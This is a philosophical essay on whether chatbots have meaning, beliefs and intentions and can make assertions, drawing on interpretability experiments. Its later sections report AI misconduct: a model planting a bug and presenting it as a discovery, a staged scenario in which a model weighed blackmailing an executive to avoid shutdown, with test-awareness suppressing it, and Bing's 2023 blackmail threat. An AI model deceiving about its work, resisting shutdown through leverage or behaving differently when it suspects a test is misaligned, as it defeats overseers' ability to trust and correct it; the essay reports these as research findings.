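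Dennett was more doubtful about machines than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1987 view that it is "empirically unlikely" that anything but an organic brain could run the right sort of program. One of his main concerns was speed, because he held that a system that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent. That concern doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers a customer in two seconds.

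### Content from a history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories of how natural selection could give a thought one content rather than another. In a standard example, a fly passes, a certain kind of activity occurs in a frog's brain, and the frog snaps at the fly. The frog's ancestors survived partly because this activity carried information about flies, so carrying that information became the activity's function. On these theories, the activity represents a fly because it has this function.

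A history of this kind explains how a state can be wrong. If someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog, the same activity occurs and the frog snaps at it. If the activity represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-pellets, and the frog would never be mistaken. But a function can go unfulfilled, as when a heart fails to pump. Millikan stresses that it may even go unfulfilled most of the time. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do.

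Dretske particularly emphasizes learning within a lifetime. Like Searle, he thinks that an adding machine doesn't really add, because we do the adding with its help. Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of you. The copy would talk like you, but Dretske holds, though many people find it hard to believe, that it would have no beliefs, because its states have no history that could give them a function. He compares such states to counterfeit money, which is worthless because of its origin even if it is indistinguishable from real money. On his view, most machines also lack the right history, but a machine that learned in the right way would have it, and its states would be genuine.

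Is training a model the right kind of history for meaning? An algorithm keeps whatever changes to the model's numbers improve its performance, which looks more like learning than like the evolution of a species. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for tracking things in the world such as parcels. A state that survives because it helps predict the word "warehouse" may only have the function of carrying information about words. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a similar conclusion by Ruyant, that such systems represent what it would be appropriate to write and not the world.

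Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that training on people's preferences after pretraining can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world. If raters reward a model for getting facts right, training preserves some of its states because they carry information about those facts. They think pretraining alone may sometimes do this too, in limited domains. Butlin and Viebahn similarly suggest that training can give a model's outputs, rather than its internal states, a descriptive function.

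A sceptic can answer that raters often can't check the facts, so the states that survive may carry information about what raters believe instead. This is a real difficulty, but it also arises for frogs. The frog's ancestors would have done equally well with a state that represented small, dark, moving things, because nearly all such things near them were flies. If uncertainty about what a state represents doesn't prevent a frog from representing anything, it shouldn't by itself prevent a model from doing so.

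*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that we set aside "etiological" functions, which come from a causal history. Instead, an AI system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about orders, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if the developer trained it only to predict text. The function of a part inside the model is whatever it does to help the whole system perform its deployment function.

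An obvious problem is that engineers usually don't know what the parts of a model do. The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they used the concrete to withstand the sea, so the paper argues that forming the plates was the minerals' function. It also argues that deployment functions suit people who study the insides of models, since they mostly want to know how a part contributes to a model's present work and why it fails.

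A model's deployment functions can differ from its training functions. If a shop found a working model whose numbers had arisen by chance, like the copy in the swamp, the model would have no training history, but it would acquire deployment functions as soon as the shop started using it. If the shop began using its chatbot to write detective stories, the function of an internal state could change without any change in the model. This seems right for a tool. But content that comes from the purposes of designers and users is derived content, so Searle could accept the whole proposal. It explains how a chatbot's states might represent a parcel for us, but it doesn't settle whether they could have original intentionality.

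Content would also not be enough to keep the chatbot informed about the parcel. Reynolds points out that a model trained only on text can inherit the effects of people's past corrections and still have no way of catching a new mistake. If a worker puts the customer's parcel back on the shelf, this can change what the chatbot writes only if it gets that information from a record, sensor or person. Two chatbots could therefore produce the same sentence with the same content, but only one of them might be able to correct it.

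### Norms before minds

John Haugeland and Robert Brandom look for original intentionality in a community. They start from the fact that words and thoughts can be wrong, which is hard to explain by looking at one person alone. Suppose that someone calls foxes "dogs" whenever the light is poor. We would call this a mistake, but nothing in her own habits marks it as one. She could adopt a rule for using the word, but she would need to understand the rule correctly, and the same problem would arise again.

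Haugeland imagines creatures who tend to act like their neighbours and to discourage neighbours who don't. Over time, this produces standard ways of doing things. A departure from them is then a mistake and not just a rarity, because the others treat it as one. In Brandom's example, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. Nobody has to state this rule. The others may beat a person who enters without a leaf, or bar him from the next festival. Barring him takes away a right, so the norm about entering the hut depends partly on a norm about who may attend the festival.

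On this view, a sound gets its meaning roughly as the leaf gets its significance. People treat the sound as giving the speaker certain responsibilities and others certain rights, and Brandom bases his account of asserting on this. The community's intentionality is original because no outsider needs to interpret what its members do. If the members treat a thermostat as believing that the room is cold, the thermostat's intentionality is derived from theirs.

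The view has trouble explaining creatures that don't seem to need a community. A hungry baby apparently wants milk before anyone has corrected her about anything, and a dog knows where it buried a bone. Defenders can say that these states are simpler than thoughts that can be put into words, but Searle will ask why simpler thoughts don't count as the beginning of meaning.

Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which participants track what each is committed and entitled to. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses this idea to argue that conversation between a person and a language model is asymmetric, because only the person keeps score. On his account, when a chatbot sends a customer a message, the customer decides whether it is correct, people are responsible for it, and it matters only if someone takes it up.

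Fenoglio doesn't think that a more capable model would change this. He considers experiments in which researchers insert a concept's representation into a model's processing and ask the model what it notices. Some models can report the concept, though not reliably. He says that even reliable reports would be evidence about causes inside the model, whereas a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge the speaker, penalise it and make it bear the consequences. Testing a system in isolation couldn't detect such a position, just as examining a piece of wood couldn't reveal that it is a queen in someone's chess game.

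The comparison with the queen shows a weakness in the argument as well as a strength. If standing depends on how people treat a thing, they could presumably change how they treat chatbots. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the required position, but he denies that a model's standing can be inferred from its abilities. Abilities surely matter, though, to whether people *can* give it that standing. No institution could make a thermostat, for example, bear the consequences of a false claim.

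### Which came first?

Searle's theory of institutions and the social theory of meaning threaten to form a circle when we put them together:

1. There are no institutions without language.
2. There is no language without intentionality.
3. There is no intentionality without institutions.

If all of these were true, none of the three could have come first, and it would be a mystery how humans acquired any of them. Searle holds the first claim firmly. He originally hoped to explain language by comparing it with games, but later decided that games presuppose language and that language is the basic institution on which the others depend. He escapes the circle by rejecting the third claim. He imagines early humans who had no words but could already perceive, remember, want things and cooperate. Their minds came from biology, and they built language on them. He thinks that once they had a shared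 way of telling one another things, commitment came with it. In the abstract of *What is Language?*, he complains that textbook accounts of language leave commitment out.

Haugeland and Brandom can't avoid the problem that way, but they don't need institutions in Searle's sense. The people around the hut enforce a norm without stating it. So the social view requires only that intentionality depend on social norms, which may be older than language. Searle might reply that what looks like a norm among creatures without words is only a habit, along with hitting members who break it.

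Understanding Society's *Searle on social ontology* (2011) argues that there is good evidence for norms nobody has put into words, and cites the philosopher David Lewis's work on convention. Lewis wrote partly to answer a similar puzzle. If people establish conventions by agreement, and need language to agree, then language can't be conventional. He answered that conventions don't need agreements. In an example from Hume, two people rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything, since each does better by keeping time with the other.

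The first claim is also less secure than Searle supposes. In *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, Tieffenbach finds three arguments for it in Searle's work. The first is that thoughts about institutions are too complex to have without language. The second is that institutional facts would be invisible if nobody represented them with symbols. The third is that people create institutional facts by performing a certain kind of speech act, which needs an outward expression. Tieffenbach rejects the first two and keeps only the third, with refinements.

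A more general way out of the circle is that language, institutions and thought could have developed together in small steps. A group might begin with a few calls, some rough expectations about sharing food, and thoughts no more complicated than these required. Slightly better signals would let them enforce slightly more demanding norms, and living under those norms would give them more to think and talk about. Neither language nor institutions would have to be fully developed before the other began. Nobody has direct evidence of how this happened, but a possible history is enough to break the circle, which was meant to show that no such history could exist.

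Children face an easier task, because the language and the norms already exist. Parents treat a baby's reaching and babbling as a request well before she could mean one, which helps her learn what requests are. She soon starts to hold others to norms herself. In experiments by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, an adult teaches a child an invented game, and a puppet then plays it differently. Three-year-olds often protest and tell the puppet how the game should go.

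Like a child, and unlike the first speakers, a chatbot arrives in a world full of language. People also treat its outputs as claims before they have settled whether it can make any. But treating a baby as a speaker changes her, and within a few years she is keeping track of what her parents have committed themselves to. A customer's complaint usually doesn't change the shop's model. Developers do correct models during training, and may use one model to grade another's answers. On the social view, it is still unclear whether any of this is holding someone to a norm or only adjusting a mechanism.

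### What each view would require of a machine

None of these views excludes a machine simply because it isn't alive. They differ in what they think is missing.

| View | Where meaning starts | What follows for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | In brains, or in anything with equivalent causal powers | Excludes in principle any machine that has only its program to rely on, but not a machine with the right powers |
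| Dennett | Nowhere in particular, since all intentionality is derived | Admits any machine whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as having beliefs and desires |
| Millikan and Dretske | In a history of selection or learning | Admits machines with the right history; philosophers dispute whether present training provides it |
| Deployment functions | In the purposes of designers and users | Admits present models, but only to derived content |
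| Haugeland and Brandom | In communities that hold their members to norms | Excludes machines that people merely interpret, but not one that took a full part in the practice |
| Fenoglio | In human scorekeeping | Excludes present chatbots however capable they become, and leaves future institutions open |

A better model would not by itself satisfy either Searle or Fenoglio. Searle's case for excluding AI systems depends on the third premise of his argument, which critics have seriously challenged but not refuted. Fenoglio's depends on who can penalise whom when the parcel turns out to be on the shelf, and new institutions might change that, but better training would not. Someone persuaded by Dretske would want to know what the developer rewarded during training. A developer might meet Dretske's requirement by training the model against accurate delivery records, but the customer could still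 hold only the shop to account.

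## Does asserting require beliefs and intentions?

Making an assertion takes more than producing a meaningful sentence. A clerk who writes "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning" to a customer normally believes it, wants the customer to believe it, and expects both of them to take it for granted from then on. Philosophers have used each of these facts to explain what assertion is, and each explanation requires something different of the speaker.

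### What the speaker must be capable of

On the belief-expression account, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Since liars assert things they don't believe, the account requires only that the speaker be capable of belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams of Williams and Bayne) required more. In a 1973 remark that Williams and Bayne quote, he said that when he called a machine's outputs assertions, the word "has got to be understood in an impoverished sense", because our concept of assertion involves *deciding* to say something that may or may not match what one believes. A machine that simply printed out whatever it believed would not be making that decision, however accurate its beliefs.

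The hearer-directed account grew out of Grice's work on meaning, and P. F. Strawson applied it to speech acts. In Justin Tiehen's version, from *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), a speaker asserts that it is raining by uttering a sentence with that meaning, intending the hearer to believe it by recognising this very intention. So the speaker must be able to form intentions about what the hearer believes and what she will make of his own intentions. This requires what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states. The account has trouble with a suspect who repeats his alibi to a detective he knows he can't convince. He seems to assert that he was at home, though he can hardly intend her to believe it.

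Robert Stalnaker's account fits the suspect's case better. He holds that to assert something is to propose adding it to the "common ground", roughly what everyone in the conversation takes for granted, and the detective can reject the proposal. The speaker has to keep track of what the common ground contains. If a chatbot writes "Your replacement is on its way" to a customer who doesn't know that her parcel was lost, it has misjudged the common ground. A chatbot can usually draw on the whole transcript, but it also needs some sensitivity to what the customer never typed or didn't take in.

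A speaker might express a belief without having any idea what a belief is. But Strawson's account and, to a lesser extent, Stalnaker's also require the speaker to have some grasp of the hearer's mind, so evidence that models have beliefs would not be enough to show that they meet either account's requirements.

### States that act like beliefs

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) looked for combinations of these numbers, or "directions", whose values differ between true and false statements. Williams and Bayne report that Marks and Tegmark found such directions in two LLaMA models.

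By itself, this is only a correlation. We could predict from a clerk's wet umbrella that he will say it's raining, but taking the umbrella away won't change what he says. Something in a model's activations might likewise correlate with truth without affecting what the model writes. To find out, researchers have to change that part of the activations, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along their directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

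Beliefs can be mistaken, so a state that always tracked the truth would be a strange sort of belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the models' own answers. The probes seemed to detect what a model judged to be true, even when the judgement was wrong, and their readings predicted whether it would retract an answer. Belief plays a similar part for a clerk, who withdraws his claim when he comes to think the parcel is still on the shelf.

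We also expect beliefs to respond to evidence and to fit together. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given relevant evidence and less confident when given irrelevant evidence, although they departed from what Bayesian theories of rational belief require. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models answered related questions consistently, and larger models did so more often. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that beliefs implanted through extra training can behave much like genuine knowledge, but that those contradicting basic facts about the world remain brittle.

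The most detailed interventions so far come from the AI company Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the representations that a model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to a person's plan to go shopping, which she can describe and think over, unlike her brain's adjustments to her posture. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of activity would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They could then swap one word's pattern for another's.

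For example, a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" was active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such replacements made the answer that matched the new pattern the most likely one 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly studied.

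They also split a model's representation of a concept into the part built from these word patterns, typically 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the small part with the same part from a different item's representation put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the rest did so in only 5%. So a probe might find a great deal of information in a part of the representation that hardly affects what the model reports.

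These findings have some independent confirmation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues 2026), a set of responses that the researchers invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the core results on another developer's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the method to miss some concepts, especially those that no single word stands for, and to produce false positives. He also considers whether exchanging "spider" might work only because its pattern already contains some of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model's processing than exchanging the answer, which counts against this. But on some of the questions Nanda tried with Qwen, the two exchanges were about equally effective.

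### Why some philosophers hesitate to call them beliefs

Some doubts concern how much of a model's behaviour these states control. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French when asked about it, and named Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it is hard to say which language it believed the passage was in.

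People can be internally divided in a similar way. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out that a visual illusion can distort what we perceive and report without affecting our hand movements, and we don't conclude from this that people lack beliefs. The most relevant state for a theory of assertion is presumably the one that governs what a speaker says when asked, and the exchange altered a state of this kind.

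The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have warned against inferring too much from probes, but they don't rule out beliefs in models, as Williams and Bayne explain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees, and treat how well models meet them as an open empirical question. If they are right, the question "Does the chatbot believe that the parcel has left?" may have no yes-or-no answer.

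It is also unclear whose beliefs these would be. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. A chatbot told to play a flat-earther will defend the flat earth, and it may likewise be only playing the helpful assistant when it says that a parcel has left. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* notes that David Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. There is some evidence for such a difference. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude play other characters, the pattern for "fictional" became active, as if the model were keeping track of the pretence. An actor who plays Iago also has his own opinions, which differ from Iago's. If a model has no other view of where the parcel is, calling its state role-play doesn't explain why that state falls short of belief.

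There is also some evidence that AI systems can meet Bernard Williams's condition that a speaker can depart from what it believes. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a test in which the model had to find a bug in some software. The model failed, planted a bug, and began presenting it as a discovery. Its internal pattern for "fake" was active as it wrote the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception.

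Gurnee and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to give principled answers if someone interrupted its work to ask, for instance, what the most honest thing to do would be. In tests where it had to report on invented bugs, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody interrupted it. Removing the patterns for words to do with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Whether the model reported what had really happened therefore depended partly on states that the researchers could identify and switch off. This means the model does more than print out whatever it believes, but whether it *decides* what to report depends on whether it has intentions.

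### From planning a word to telling someone something

Researchers have studied intentions in models less than beliefs. Eric Todd and colleagues (2023) found function vectors, compact patterns that stand for a task such as translating into Spanish or finding the opposite of a word. Williams and Bayne report that adding or blocking such a pattern can start or stop the task across a wide range of texts. They suggest that function vectors resemble the husband's shopping list more than the detective's, since the output is supposed to match the pattern. This resemblance doesn't show that models have intentions, because the "delicates" setting on a washing machine also determines what the machine does next, and nobody thinks a washing machine has intentions.

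Planning ahead is more like intending. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The pattern for "fight" was active before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light", the line ended in "the morning light". The swap changed "coming" as well as the last word, so the model had been choosing its words to suit an ending it had not yet written.

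Dehaene and Naccache describe another of the experiments as evidence that a model's later stages of processing carry "the intention to output a given word". Even if they are right, that intention is not enough for assertion on Strawson's account. Someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone also intends to say "raining", but he doesn't intend to get anyone to believe that it is. In their response to the research, Butlin and three colleagues say that models might use these representations to weigh options against their goals and interests, but they don't claim that anyone has shown this.

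On Strawson's account, the chatbot asserts "Your parcel left this morning" only if it intends to change what the customer believes by letting her see that intention. Tiehen argues that no language model can have such an intention.

### Tiehen's argument from causation

Tiehen takes no stand on whether models have intentions. He is even willing to let a speaker have "objectives" instead, in case intentions require consciousness. He denies only that models can have intentions or objectives *about mental states*. His argument, in outline, is:

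1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. Understanding minds requires a causal theory, which says, for instance, that beliefs and desires combine to cause actions.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. Speech acts require intentions about the hearer's mental states, and so require a theory of mind.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and depends on the difference between correlation and intervention, which also matters in the experiments. Church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. If so, hearing the prayers is good evidence that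 rain is coming, but praying doesn't cause it. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not. The records alone fit this explanation and the one on which prayer works equally well, so choosing between them requires prior causal assumptions. Pearl thinks that standard models start without such assumptions and learn only statistics.

This is convincing for a system that sees only church records, but a language model's training text may also include the economists' explanation. Pearl accepts that a machine could escape the problem by using causal models that people supply, and people have written down many. Most of us learned that smoking causes cancer by being told, not by running a trial. Some later training, such as rewarding a model for code that runs, is also more like intervening than watching.

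None of this proves that models understand causation. Tiehen can reply that a model learns only how people use the word "cause". But this is a general doubt about whether a model trained on words can learn about anything other than words, and Pearl's argument doesn't establish it. The exchange experiments also leave the question open, because they show what causes what inside a model, not that the model represents causes. Tiehen acknowledges that researchers dispute the premise, and mostly works out what would follow if it were true.

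Tiehen takes the second premise from what he regards as the dominant account in psychology of how we understand other people. He sets aside a rival account, on which we use our own minds to simulate theirs. Someone who favours the rival account can therefore accept everything Pearl says and still reject the conclusion.

He spends more time on how well models do on psychologists' tests. In one that Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 in 2023, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look for the photo where she had left it. The psychologist Michal Kosinski estimated that year that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on such tasks. Winnie Street and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions with six layers, of the kind "I know that you believe that I want...", and it got 93% right, compared with 82% for human adults. But Tomer Ullman found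 that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 do much worse, and Williams and Bayne concluded in 2024 that models' reasoning about minds was at best brittle. All of these models are now old, so we can't infer much from their results about a chatbot in 2026.

Tiehen's main reply doesn't depend on which model passes. A child can't see other people's pain and has to infer it as the hidden cause of what they do. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". A model could learn how such words go together and answer the test questions without inferring a hidden cause. This is a good reason not to rely on test scores alone. But it would explain away almost any score, so Tiehen needs other evidence that could count against him, and he proposes some.

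### Lies and blackmail

Tiehen argues that if models understood minds, they would constantly use that understanding to plead, lie or threaten to get what they want. He says that regular lies or blackmail threats would be far more compelling evidence of theory of mind than any test score, but he finds very little such evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you" to the philosopher Seth Lazar, but did nothing to follow up on the threat.

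Gurnee and colleagues provide a better case. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The patterns for "leverage" and "scandal" became active as it read about the affair, and those for "threat" and "survival" became active when it read about the shutdown. It attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

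Blackmail works by making someone afraid of what others will find out, so it is hard to describe the plan without mentioning what people know and want. Tiehen could say that the model was just continuing a familiar kind of story, but if he explains every threat and every lie this way, no result of his own test can count against him. The evidence weakens his position but is not decisive, because the blackmail was rare, the scenario was artificial, and the researchers had tampered with the model first.

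The rarity of blackmail doesn't help Tiehen much either. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and reasoned that blackmail is wrong. Many people who understand one another well also never blackmail anyone. A shop's chatbot may also have few goals that it could advance by deceiving a customer about her parcel.

His fourth premise is the easiest to reject, as he recognises. If a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief, then a model with no theory of mind could still make assertions on the belief-expression account. So even if his first two premises are true, his argument rules out machine assertion only on theories that require the speaker to represent the hearer's mind.

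### Toddlers and distracted adults

These conditions may also be too strong for people. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" seems to be telling her parents something, though children under three arguably can't intend for other people to recognise their intentions. Williams and Bayne use such cases to argue for an in-between category of proto-assertion. They also cite evidence that adults often rely on cruder habits instead of forming such intentions. A man who tells a stranger the time while hurrying for a train probably hasn't considered how she will recognise his intention to inform her.

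The example of the hurrying man shows that asserting doesn't require nested intentions on every occasion, but it leaves open whether a speaker must be capable of having them. If the stranger looked puzzled, he could repeat himself, and if someone asked why he had spoken, he could say that he wanted her to know the time. So a defender of the hearer-directed account can require only the capacity for nested intentions, just as defenders of the belief-expression account fell back on a capacity when they had to allow for lies.

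Toddlers make this position harder to defend, because they seem to lack even the capacity. Its defender must either say that a toddler's "Zoo!" falls short of full assertion or require something less, such as some sensitivity to what the hearer knows and needs to know. Williams and Bayne think language models may already have this sensitivity.

But neither case gives a reason to drop the requirement that an asserter be capable of belief. The toddler says "Zoo!" because she remembers the zoo, and the man says "ten past three" because he has just looked at his watch. The reply therefore reduces how much a speaker must understand about the hearer, perhaps to a level that a chatbot can reach, but the speaker's own beliefs matter as much as before.

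In the shop example, it therefore matters what produced the sentence about the parcel. A chatbot that has read the tracking entry may be in a state that the entry caused, that leads it to write the sentence, and that would change if someone corrected the entry. A chatbot that is guessing has no such state, but if it can have beliefs at all, it still makes a claim, as the careless clerk does. If chatbots can't have beliefs, then on the belief-expression account neither chatbot has claimed anything.

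## Can the norms of assertion bind a machine?

Several philosophers think an utterance is an assertion because it is subject to certain rules, such as a rule against saying what you don't know. A clerk who tells a customer that her parcel has left, without having checked, breaks that rule even if the parcel has left. The customer can complain that he shouldn't have said it unless he knew. Nobody would make that complaint to a clock, because we don't hold clocks to such rules. If these philosophers are right, finding belief-like states in a chatbot won't settle whether it asserts, because we also need to know whether the rules apply to it.

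### A rule and a score

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that assertion is the speech act defined by a particular rule: one must assert something only if one knows it. Speakers break this rule all the time and still assert, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. A spectator who picks up the ball in the stands isn't playing, because the rule against handling it doesn't apply to him. Whether chatbots can assert therefore depends mainly on whether the knowledge rule applies to them. It matters less that they often write things they don't know, since human speakers do that too.

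Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, explains that Williamson argues for his rule partly from what speakers convey about themselves. Someone who gives an order represents himself as having the authority to give it. If only knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert, then anyone who asserts something represents himself as knowing it. This would explain why "Whales are mammals, but I don't know that they are" sounds contradictory, although it could easily be true of someone. Graham replies that there are other explanations, such as Peter van Elswyk's proposal that plain statements in English contain a silent "I know".

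Other philosophers think the rule for assertion requires only truth, or justification, or belief, rather than knowledge. Suppose a warehouse worker scans the wrong label, so the tracking record incorrectly shows that a customer's parcel has left. A clerk who trusts the record and tells the customer so breaks the knowledge and truth rules, but not the justification or belief rules.

In 2013, John Turri tested what ordinary speakers think about such cases. In his example, Maria keeps a very accurate inventory of her watches, and a guest asks whether she owns a certain Rolex. The inventory lists one. When participants read that the inventory was wrong, over 80% said that Maria should not tell her guest she owned one, compared with 3% when they read that it was right. Graham points out that "should" can be about what a rule permits or about what would achieve someone's aim, so this result may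 be weaker evidence than it seems that people think a rule requires truth. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann reran the experiment, and 180 of 202 participants said that Maria should not tell her guest she owned one. When half of these 180 had to choose one explanation, 64% said that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth but would not violate a rule, and 35% said that she would fail in that intention and also violate a rule.

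Graham concludes that our norm of assertion does not require knowledge or even truth. That would make the norm easier for a chatbot to meet, since it could do so even when it relied on a record that happened to be wrong. But meeting a norm is different from being subject to it. A spectator who never touches the ball hasn't broken the handball rule, but the rule doesn't apply to him because he isn't playing.

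Brandom's scorekeeping account concerns what follows from an assertion. The clerk's claim commits him to defending or withdrawing it, and it entitles the customer to repeat it. If she tells her sister, who asks how she knows, she can refer her sister to the clerk. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term for this, "epistemic buck-passing". It works only if the last person to whom the question is referred can answer it.

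A chatbot could meet Williamson's condition for assertion without meeting Brandom's. Williamson's rule concerns what a speaker needs before speaking, and access to the tracking records might supply that. Brandom's commitment requires a speaker that still exists afterwards to answer for what it said. If the customer comes back a week later and reaches a new run of the model with no record of the conversation, that run can discuss the old message as a stranger might, but it is not at all clear that this is the speaker she wants to hold to account.

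### What puts a rule in force

Peter Pagin observes that people can play chess only if its rules are in force, and that assertion likewise requires its norm to be in force and to apply to the utterance. Williams and Bayne quote him because this raises the question of what would put the norm in force for a given speaker.

Perhaps a norm of assertion binds only speakers who understand it. Williams and Bayne think that this would not exclude chatbots. Chatbots behave largely as the norms require, so it is plausible that they encode them at least implicitly, and we may have no reason to ask for more than that. But understanding seems insufficient, since a spectator may know the handball rule better than the players do and still not be bound by it.

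Perhaps the speaker also has to accept the norm. That would explain why the spectator, who hasn't agreed to play, isn't bound by the rules. It doesn't easily explain why a con man who thinks that honesty is for fools is as answerable as anyone for what he tells his victims. We could say that he accepts the norm simply by speaking as though he did, but then a chatbot may be able to accept it in the same way. If acceptance instead requires an intention to be answerable, the answer depends on whether chatbots have intentions, which is disputed.

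On a third view, a norm is in force for those whom others hold to it. This view can account for the con man, because his victims will hold him to his word whatever he thinks of the practice. Graham's discussion supports the view to some extent. He cites Pagin for the point that people don't enforce constitutive rules as such, but enforce social norms by blaming and praising one another. So even if Williamson is right that a rule defines assertion, the rule alone would not explain why the customer can make trouble for the clerk. But people also get angry at printers, so holding something to a norm must involve more than being angry with it.

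Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning program that produces "There is a tiger" when given pictures of tigers conforms to a norm of English. A person who says the same words on seeing Schlangen's oversized tabby can participate in that norm, because someone can correct him, and he can give his reasons, dispute the correction, or ask who says that this is how one ought to use the word. Children learn to talk through such exchanges. Schlangen cites a finding that about half of the attempts to communicate by infants aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair.

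In 2022 Schlangen thought that language systems could only conform to the norms, not participate. A chatbot in 2026 will explain how a tabby differs from a tiger and concede the point if it has made a mistake, so it participates if participating means taking part in such exchanges. But Schlangen also thought that the organisations that deploy a system must take on its "commitments", because the system can't suffer the consequences when a commitment turns out to be unwarranted. Better chatbots don't obviously affect this reason for excluding machines.

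Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that such requirements reflect the nature of human speakers more than the nature of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they suggest checking each proposed norm to see whether a machine-learning system could follow it. They predict that current theories will prove too centred on humans, and that a notion of assertion that fits machines can be abstracted from them. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever don't supply the new theory or show that it would be better than the existing ones. This objection is fair, because anyone can define a kind of "assertion" that chatbots perform, but a customer would still want to know whether anyone could be held responsible for it.

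### The thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn have worked out the idea of being held to a norm in the most detail. Besides outputs with a descriptive function, they require that the agents a speaker deals with can sanction it, because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. As Williams and Bayne set it out, sanctionability has three parts:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
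2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A clerk meets all three. His colleagues remember that he told customers their parcels had left when he hadn't looked. He notices that they now double-check what he says, and this makes his job harder and less pleasant.

Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to show that the third part is needed. It has a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People therefore track its accuracy, and it responds to their tracking. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They think it lacks an interest in being believed.

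The example may not isolate the third condition, though. The thermometer also can't explain how it arrived at its reading, distinguish a challenge from an accidental button press, or take back one claim while standing by another. Any of these might explain why we don't credit it with assertions. A fairer test would use a system that could do all of this and still had nothing to lose, but that is more or less a chatbot, and people disagree about whether chatbots make assertions.

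People who don't care about their reputation cause a different problem. A clerk who has just won the lottery and is about to emigrate might spend his last afternoon at work telling customers whatever comes into his head. He would certainly be lying to them. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned, and that losing all credibility would be bad for the clerk whether he minds or not, because he would need a doctor to believe him if he had chest pains.

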